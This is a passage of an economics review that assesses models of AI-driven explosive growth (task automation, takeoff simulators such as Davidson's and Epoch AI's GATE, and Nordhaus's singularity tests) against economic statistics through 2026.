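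Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, takes an elasticity of about 0.5 from the same survey, after correction for publication bias. Using data from 61 US industries between 1987 and 2021, he estimates 0.43 in his best-fitting model and 0.47 in the second-best. He also shows that an elasticity below 1 is puzzling because it implies that measured capital productivity fell, by about 1% a year in his best-fitting model. Given how wages, capital and output changed, capital and labor can both have become more productive only if the elasticity is above 1.38.

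Automation can explain this decline in measured capital productivity. If firms spread their machines over more tasks, each task gets less capital, and capital looks less productive even though every machine is better than before. Jones and Tonetti base their accounting on this idea and, using a longer series, also find a decline of 1% a year.

Young is less sure how much growth came from moving tasks. In his best model, moving tasks accounts for between a sixth and a third of TFP growth, but in his second-best model it could account for all of that growth. The two models differ mainly in how easily firms can substitute purchased materials and services for capital and labor. These shares are not directly comparable with the 87%, which also counts decades of improvement in machines after they took over a task. Young could estimate the elasticity only by assuming that shocks to the productivity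 of different inputs are unrelated. Economists have known since the 1970s that ordinary data on prices and quantities cannot identify both the elasticity and the direction of technical change without some assumption of this kind.

*A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, 2024) also treats tasks as hard to substitute for one another. In its model, automation raises capital's share of income while better machines lower it, so the share can stay steady, as it did in the United States for most of the period since 1950. But Jones and Liu infer the automated share of tasks from industry data instead of measuring it separately, and they assume that workers never improve at a task. According to Jones and Tonetti, this method shows little growth in the productivity of manufacturing machines since 1960, in contrast with an advantage of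 3 points a year or more. The division between more automation and better machines therefore depends heavily on the method.

The value of σ for AI is also unsettled. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, following research on substitution between three broad groups of occupations. They note that some estimates are above 1. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work from 19% to 50%.

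### Whether AI will follow the old pace

The best argument for extrapolating the past pace of automation is that it barely changed while computers, industrial robots and the internet spread through the economy. Although each of these technologies looked revolutionary, machines still took over less than 2% of the remaining human tasks a year.

Bayesian Investor replies that those machines each did particular tasks, while AI systems now learn skills that transfer between tasks. This change is about a decade old, and the data in the accounting end between 2017 and 2023, too early for the change to have affected them much. A long record of special-purpose machines is weak evidence about a general-purpose one. But the record does not show a faster pace either, so the case for a break from the past trend has to rest on what AI systems can do.

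Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. Because the model has a single stock of ideas, research cannot concentrate on the tasks that limit output, where new machines would earn the most. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own improvement, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. AI could also change how research works, for instance by making earlier discoveries easier to find and combine.

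The last three points are real gaps. The first is a weaker objection to the historical estimates, because companies have always had an incentive to automate their most expensive bottlenecks, and the measured pace of automation already includes their efforts. The first point would matter more if AI made it much easier to develop a machine for whatever task was scarcest.

In the model, income per person grows at the rate workers improve plus x/(1 − σ), as long as capital's share of income is steady and Z is constant. If workers improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the rate since 1950. If σ is 0.5, the required rate is about 15%. Automation would have to be faster still if firms could not build machines quickly enough to keep capital's share from rising.

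In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the automation of cognitive work approaches that speed. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, taking over very roughly 15% of what remains each year. GDP growth reaches 15% in 2030, even though research contributes little in their model and tasks remain hard to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti call their two calibrations extremes, but growth in their computer scenario is only 6.1% that year. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any scenario, and in their mildest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

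Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti over growth rates to physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once no essential task needs a person, the difficulty of substituting for human work no longer limits growth, though energy and other inputs still could.

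That reasoning is correct within the model, but the date depends on robots. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks in tests by the AI evaluation organization METR. Those tests mostly involve software, and the claim that physical work will follow the same trend is based on a few demonstrations of robot dexterity. Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their scenarios, which is largely why the scenarios don't extend beyond 2030.

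## Simulations of AI takeoff and the sources of their parameters

Takeoff simulators add assumptions about AI to a growth model, because neither historical growth nor the past pace of automation shows how fast AI would take over the work humans still do. The most important assumption links computing power to the share of human work that AI can do.

The best-known simulator appears in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100%. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines an automation model like that of Aghion and his coauthors with a framework by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI using comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

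### From investment to automation and back

Davidson's model repeats the same steps in each period:

1. Companies spend money on chip research, software research and larger training runs.
2. The model multiplies spending on the largest training run by the number of operations a dollar buys and by the efficiency of AI software. The product is called effective compute.
3. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 operations with 2020 software would train an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 would train one able to do all of them.
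4. AI takes over its share of tasks in the economy and in chip and software research. Both speed up, although the remaining human tasks and limited equipment hold them back.
5. Higher output pays for more computing power, and research makes each dollar of it go further.

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's value once it can automate about 6% of tasks, and spending grows faster from then on. In his model, AI speeds up research only on chips and software.

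*GATE* (2025), a model by the research organization Epoch AI, has a similar loop but a different rule for investment. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, choosing the mix that makes people best off over time. Some of the computing power trains AI, and the rest runs it as "digital workers" that produce output together with people and capital. At the default settings, each tenfold increase in effective training compute past a threshold automates about another 15% of all tasks. The model holds all other technology constant, which leaves out one of the main routes to explosive growth. One reason for this choice is that letting AI improve that technology could make growth hyperbolic, and the planner's calculation cannot easily handle unlimited future consumption.

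In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), investment does not speed up AI progress. Tasks in the model differ in how much computation they require, and the limit of what machines can do rises at a fixed rate, as in Moore's law. People save part of output as capital, which does the automated tasks.

Korinek and Suh's four scenarios differ mainly in how many very hard tasks there are. In "business as usual", some tasks always remain too hard for machines, which take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years or 5 years. In the last, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. In one extension, output becomes infinite at a finite date if machines also do enough of the research. In another, growth eventually stops if a fixed resource has a weight of 10% in production and other technology does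 not improve.

### What the simulations predict

In June 2023, Davidson used a simple calculation to estimate that going from 20% to 100% automation would take about eight years without any help from AI. A fuller version with more bottlenecks gave 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research and output cut this to five. Running 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters gave a median of about three years, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043.

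Two years before full automation, the median doubling time for GWP is 2.4 years, or growth of about 33% a year. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use. His own estimate of takeoff length, which allows for such omissions, also has a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

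Korinek and Suh's March 2024 version gives growth of about 2% a year under business as usual and 18% after full automation. The second figure follows from a short formula:

growth = (output per unit of capital − discount rate − depreciation) / aversion to uneven consumption

With Korinek and Suh's values, the growth rate is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year, which requires investing 56% of output. Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* gives the more general rule that growth under full automation equals the investment share times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. The world now saves about 27% of its output, according to the GATE paper. At that rate, Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy would grow only 3.5% a year, so their headline result depends as much on saving as on AI.

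GATE produces faster growth. Epoch AI (2025) announced the model in March 2025 and reported that growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3%. That June, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that the default forecast for 2027 was 23% growth, which they considered extremely unlikely. In their simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

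### Where the numbers come from

In the table, a value is "estimated" if the modelers derived it from historical data on the quantity itself, "borrowed" if they took it from another setting, and "judged" if they chose it themselves from loose evidence.

| Parameter | Davidson | *GATE* | Korinek and Suh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to chip research (doublings of efficiency per doubling of research) | Estimated: about 5 | Estimated: 5.2, from Davidson's analysis of graphics chips | Not in the main scenarios |
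| Returns to software research (same measure) | Estimated from weak data: 1.25 | Borrowed from fields such as computer vision and chess: 1.25 | Not in the main scenarios |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Judged: 0.67 | Borrowed from economy-wide estimates: 0.61 | Standard value: 0.5 |
| Computing power needed to automate all work | Judged, using Cotra's framework: 10^36 operations | Borrowed from Cotra: 10^36.5 operations | Judged: dates from a forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton |
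| Investment response | Judged from the chip industry, wartime munitions and postwar defense research | Planner's choice, with preferences borrowed from studies of consumers | Households' choice, with standard preferences |
| Adjustment costs | No cost formula; judged limits on spending growth | Ordinary capital: borrowed from UK data. Chips: time estimated from factory construction, steepness judged | None in the main scenarios |

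Davidson's model and GATE have similar computing requirements, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces both to Cotra's method, so they are not independent evidence. Some of GATE's parameter values are also unclear because the tables and text of its paper disagree. For example, the maximum improvement in software efficiency is 10,000-fold in one and 100,000-fold in the other.

Returns to research have a better historical basis. If one doubling of research produces five doublings of chip efficiency, beta is 0.2, the same value Bloom and colleagues found for chip density. For software, 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research give a beta of 0.8, but Davidson describes the data as massively uncertain. He assumed that software for training advanced AI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, an assumption he called conservative.

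*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a much faster recent estimate, a doubling every 4.5 months. With that rate, Davidson's simple calculation gives about three years instead of eight, before counting any contribution from AI. The comparison is rough, since more efficient training on known tasks may not bring new abilities equally fast. But it shows that even a parameter based on data can quickly become outdated.

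The results also depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Automating three-quarters of tasks could raise output up to 64-fold with Davidson's value of 0.67, but only up to about sevenfold with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. GATE's value of 0.61 may be too high, because economy-wide elasticities normally measure substitution between capital and labor, not between tasks.

### Which parameters matter most

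Davidson moved each parameter from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up, keeping the others fixed. He ranked the most important ones as follows:

1. The computing power needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. How much less computing power is enough for 20% of them.
3. How much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. Returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate chip and software research than other work.
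6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking longer.

Of these parameters, only the returns to software research are estimated mainly from a historical series of spending and progress, and the data in that series are poor. Better data exist for the returns to chip research, but that parameter is not on the list.

The top two parameters are judgments based on loose comparisons. To estimate how much harder full automation is than 20% automation, Davidson looked at how intelligence varies with brain size, which suggested a factor of about 100, and at the improvement from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, which suggested about 100,000. He settled on 10,000 but thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

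Lowering the median training requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortened takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years. A wider gap between 20% and 100% automation lengthens takeoff but brings full automation forward, because AI starts helping with research earlier.

Korinek and Suh's results are similarly sensitive to an assumption about AI. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), their scenarios differ mainly in the distribution of task complexity, which no historical growth series measures.

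### Criticism and replies

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for treating chips and software realistically. For example, better software in the model improves every existing chip, while better hardware helps only new ones. His main objection was that the model holds constant how easily AI can substitute for human work. An AI that begins as an assistant to experienced workers might later supervise or replace them, which could change the forecast substantially. He also called several of the model's cost assumptions controversial and wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would change the planner's choices.

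The GATE paper acknowledges that the relationship between human and AI work is likely to change over time. Epoch AI built optional settings that make the planner undervalue research, make it unsure how far automation can go, or prevent workers from changing tasks. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three and still found growth of 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation. This result is a good answer to the objection that GATE relies on perfect foresight and easy job changes, but it does not address Golub's main point, because none of the settings lets substitutability change.

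GATE's investment prediction is a bigger problem. Its planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, over 100 times the actual starting level of roughly $200 billion a year given in the paper. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Weaker research incentives and uncertainty together lower the planner's initial investment only from 24% to 15% of world output. Because the investment boom drives the growth forecasts, a miss this large in the first simulated year is a strong reason to distrust them.

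Potlogea and Ho point out that some critics say GATE ignores robotics and slow adoption, while others say it underestimates how quickly AI could improve itself. These errors would push the results in opposite directions, but they need not cancel out. Potlogea and Ho's more modest conclusion, that models like this make it hard to be nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen, holds up better. Epoch AI itself advises against treating the results as precise predictions. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, it describes a model with more than forty parameters and optional settings that can make the simulation especially unstable.

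The September 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues replaces the planner with an assumption about how capital responds to higher returns. Its three scenarios roughly span published forecasts, and in the most extreme, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Faster research adds less than 1% to labor productivity. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. They compare their extreme scenario with Davidson's model and GATE, among others, so its resemblance to those older forecasts does not independently confirm them.

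### Why past growth does not determine the later path

A simulator can match the present economy exactly and still predict the future wrongly, because different parameter values can produce the same past. Korinek and Suh chose the initial share of automated tasks and the capital stock so that workers receive 66% of income. Other combinations of these two values match that figure and the return on capital equally well, and adjusting the pace of automation somewhat gives each combination the same initial growth. The table shows three of these combinations, with all other values unchanged.

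| Tasks machines do at the start | Output per unit of capital after full automation | Growth after full automation, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.30 | 8 |
| 61% (Korinek and Suh) | 0.50 | 18 |
| 81% (Jones and Tonetti's estimate for 2023) | 0.89 | 37 |

The same problem affects research. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, we can estimate beta from their growth rates, but not lambda, the effect of extra effort. If software research grows 25% a year and beta is 0.8, software efficiency grows 31% a year whether lambda is 1 or 0.4. If AI then suddenly raised research effort tenfold, efficiency growth would jump to more than 300% a year with a lambda of 1, but only to about 78% with a lambda of 0.4. GATE's estimate of lambda starts from the value of 0.4 found for Stockfish, a chess program, because lambda cannot be estimated from the steady trend in AI.

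Davidson checked the simulations against the present by redrawing any parameters that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of chip and software research. The remaining takeoffs still lasted from about four months at the 1st percentile to 28 years at the 99th.

The most useful evidence for narrowing this range would come from a period when research effort rises far faster than its past trend. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the returns to research under such conditions as future work. Better data on steady growth would not narrow the range much.

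## Signs of acceleration in current economic statistics

If AI were about to cause explosive growth, some economic statistics should change beforehand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) identified these statistics and checked whether they were changing in the US. The results below come from a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017), whose data mostly end in 2014 or 2015, before large language models became widespread.

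### Nordhaus's model and tests

Nordhaus divides the inputs to production into information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else, which he calls labor. Information capital, K, improves at a fast, steady rate, and A measures its quality. With k for capital's share of income,

output growth = k·(growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − k)·growth of labor

The next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If it is above 1, firms shift toward information capital as it improves, and k rises toward 1. Output then becomes proportional to A·K, as in the full-automation model, and growth speeds up as long as A keeps improving. If the elasticity is below 1, k falls toward zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the labor force.

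In one simulation, Nordhaus held labor constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then became enormous after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passed 80%. Wages also rose at an increasing rate, although workers' share of income shrank toward zero.

The model suggests six tests:

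| Sign of an approaching explosion | What Nordhaus found | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | 1.08 or 0.66 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous | – |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed | – |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
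| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly after 1960 | Failed | – |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and research | Passed | More than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains showing up as faster productivity growth outside information technology | No general acceleration | Failed | – |

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward the products whose prices fell fastest, which would raise average growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they shifted slightly the other way, lowering growth by about 0.1 points a year.

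Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His results support this conclusion for the period he studied, but his projected dates are weak forecasts because he assumed that capital's share and information capital would keep rising at their past pace, whereas the hypothesis he was testing implies that the pace will increase. The elasticity test is also less decisive than it looks, because growth can explode in Jones and Tonetti's model even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

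The draft also contains an arithmetic slip. Nordhaus supposes that official statistics understate productivity growth in consumer information technology by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper limit. Since these products make up about 2.5% of GDP, he says this would lower measured overall productivity growth by 0.025 points a year. The correct figure is 0.25 points, which could hide a modest improvement in productivity growth but is too small to hide explosive growth.

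In an online discussion of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter thought economic trends alone would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below half. The commenter did not trust Nordhaus's method more than Roodman's, because Nordhaus's relies on a short run of data and stronger assumptions about technology, but did think recent stagnation should delay Roodman's forecast by at least 20 to 40 years.

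### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's six tests every month. It drops two of the others because the data are too hard to maintain, and the third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could move in either direction. Companies may build a lot of capital before it raises output much, which would raise the ratio, but under full automation each unit of capital should produce more and more, which would lower it.

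The lab has added other indicators, including interest rates, which should rise if people save less because they expect to be much richer soon. Another is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up paying for capital instead of labor, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making electronics, and everything needed to make them, without people.

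The grades on July 1, 2026 were as follows:

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labor productivity and energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any sector |
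| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, and its two "strong" grades are less impressive than they sound because of how it assigns them. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, then simulate the normal range of variation around the trend's 2010 level. A reading in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. Because the comparison level stays fixed at 2010, an indicator can receive a high grade by continuing to rise at its old pace. The researchers chose this deliberately because they count a persistent trend as evidence. Both indicators with strong grades have continued long upward trends, so neither shows a recent break.

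The mild grades are also sensitive to small changes. Another, undated version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker grades real interest rates neutral instead of mild, with the same comment that they are elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

### Growth, productivity and profits

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose about 1.1% during the quarter itself.

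Such figures are noisy. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, notes that the 4.3% is 0.9 percentage points higher than the first estimate and that forecasters' early estimate for the next quarter is 2.9%. The estimate of second-quarter growth was also revised, from the 1.5% that Batten (2026) reported in August in *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* to 2.2%.

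Productivity also grew faster in the third quarter than over the whole year. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the whole year, nonfarm productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% figure came out before the upward revision to GDP. If hours worked stay the same, a revision of that size would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly figure, leaving it well within the normal range.

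The division of income between capital and labor has changed more clearly. Corporate profits rose 22.8% in the year to the second quarter, Batten reports, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no sign that the long rise in capital's share is ending. This fits Nordhaus's prediction of a rising capital share, but greater market power or weak bargaining by workers would also raise it. Nordhaus cautioned that economists did not understand the earlier rise well, and that housing and measurement problems might explain much of it.

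Even if the rise comes from automation, the projected date has barely changed. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of private business income at 42% in 2023. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2104.

These figures cover only the United States, whereas the long-run models describe the world. The United States produces about 15% of world output after adjusting for price differences, so two extra percentage points of American growth add only about 0.3 points to growth in gross world product.

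### Building data centers and using them

Building a data center adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the data center ever makes anyone more productive. Suppose spending on data centers rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in one year, and domestic companies do all the work with labor and equipment that would otherwise have been idle. Growth that year is a percentage point higher. If spending then stays at 2% of GDP, the boost to growth disappears, even though data centers' share of GDP is still double what it was.

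Imports reduce the effect further. An imported chip adds to investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import. According to Batten's figures, business spending on equipment and intellectual property helped raise US growth in the second quarter of 2026, while imports grew at an annual rate of 12.5% and trade subtracted 1.1 percentage points from growth.

Output per hour is a better sign of AI's usefulness than GDP, but unlike TFP it also rises when workers are given more equipment. A lasting productivity gain from AI should raise TFP growth in the industries that use it, not just increase output in the industries that build and supply it.

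Some economists think this gain has begun. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in Fortune (2026) that a productivity revival was under way. In the same article, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in late 2025 while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. The evidence from this sector is reasonable, but the lab's own tracker showed no break in economy-wide productivity growth by July 2026. The weak-link models also predict a boom confined to one small sector.

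By mid-2025, people used generative AI in only about 5.7% of work hours, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If they got 30% more done in those hours, total output per hour would be about 1.7% higher. This increase in the level of productivity would raise its growth rate only while AI use was spreading, unless the tools improved or took over more work.

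### How long a change takes to show

Suppose productivity growth rises from 2% to 2.5% a year and stays there. Annual US productivity growth typically differs from its average by roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so a few good years prove little. A common standard is to require an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of years needed is then

n = (2.49 × σ / d)²

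Here σ is the typical yearly variation and d is the change in average growth, both in percentage points. The 2.49 comes from the two chosen probabilities.

| New growth rate | Years needed if σ = 1 | Years needed if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 56 |
| 3% | 7 | 14 |
| 4% | 2 | 4 |
| 6% | 1 | 1 |

Quarterly data would not shorten the wait much, because average growth over a period depends only on the levels at its start and end. The calculation also assumes that one year's deviation does not affect the next and that the old average was exactly 2%. Detection takes longer if good years tend to follow good years or if the old average is uncertain.

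Showing that growth keeps rising is harder than showing that it has risen once. If the growth rate increases by b points each year, the number of years needed is roughly

n = (12 × (2.49 × σ / b)²)^(1/3)

In Jones and Tonetti's continuation scenario, growth in income per person rises by about half a percentage point over 50 years, or 0.01 points a year. Detecting that trend would take about 90 years even with the lower variation. In their computer scenario, growth rises by 0.35 points a year in the 2030s. Detecting that trend would take about nine years, although the high level of growth would be obvious much sooner.

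A large one-time gain could look like acceleration for a long time. In the weak-link formula, making all cognitive work infinitely productive raises output by 19% when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Spread over 20 years, that gain adds almost 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. Productivity growth would be nearly 3% for two decades, long enough to be statistically convincing, and then return to 2%.

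### Evidence that would favor one kind of model

The models disagree most clearly about what happens after the first gains:

| Statistic | Would favor accelerating growth | Would favor weak links |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Above 4% for several years and still rising | A rise of a point or less that later fades |
| Where productivity rises | In most industries, including construction and care | Mainly in software and other cognitive work |
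| Spending on computing | A growing share of all spending, even as computing gets cheaper | A flat or falling share once the building boom ends |
| Capital's share of income | Continues rising toward 100% | Levels off or falls as scarce human work earns more |
| Capital's supply-chain share in electronics | Rises toward 100% | Stays roughly where it is |

A rising capital share does not distinguish explosive growth from a weak-link economy in the short run, because it can rise in either while machines take over more tasks. The supply-chain measure is more informative because it bears directly on whether machines can build more machines without people. It was flat or falling slightly in mid-2026.

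Share prices are weaker evidence of acceleration. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, the economist Baker argues that productivity would have to grow 4% to 5% a year to justify these prices, unless profits take a much larger share of income. High prices may show that investors expect such growth, but Baker thinks they reflect a bubble.

Current productivity growth of around 2% fits weak-link models better than models in which partial automation quickly produces very fast growth. It provides little evidence about whether growth will explode later, because Jones and Tonetti's paths toward explosive and slow growth look alike for decades. The fastest forecasts are much easier to check. For example, GATE's default settings implied growth of 23% for 2027, and a change that large would be clear despite ordinary variation and later data revisions.
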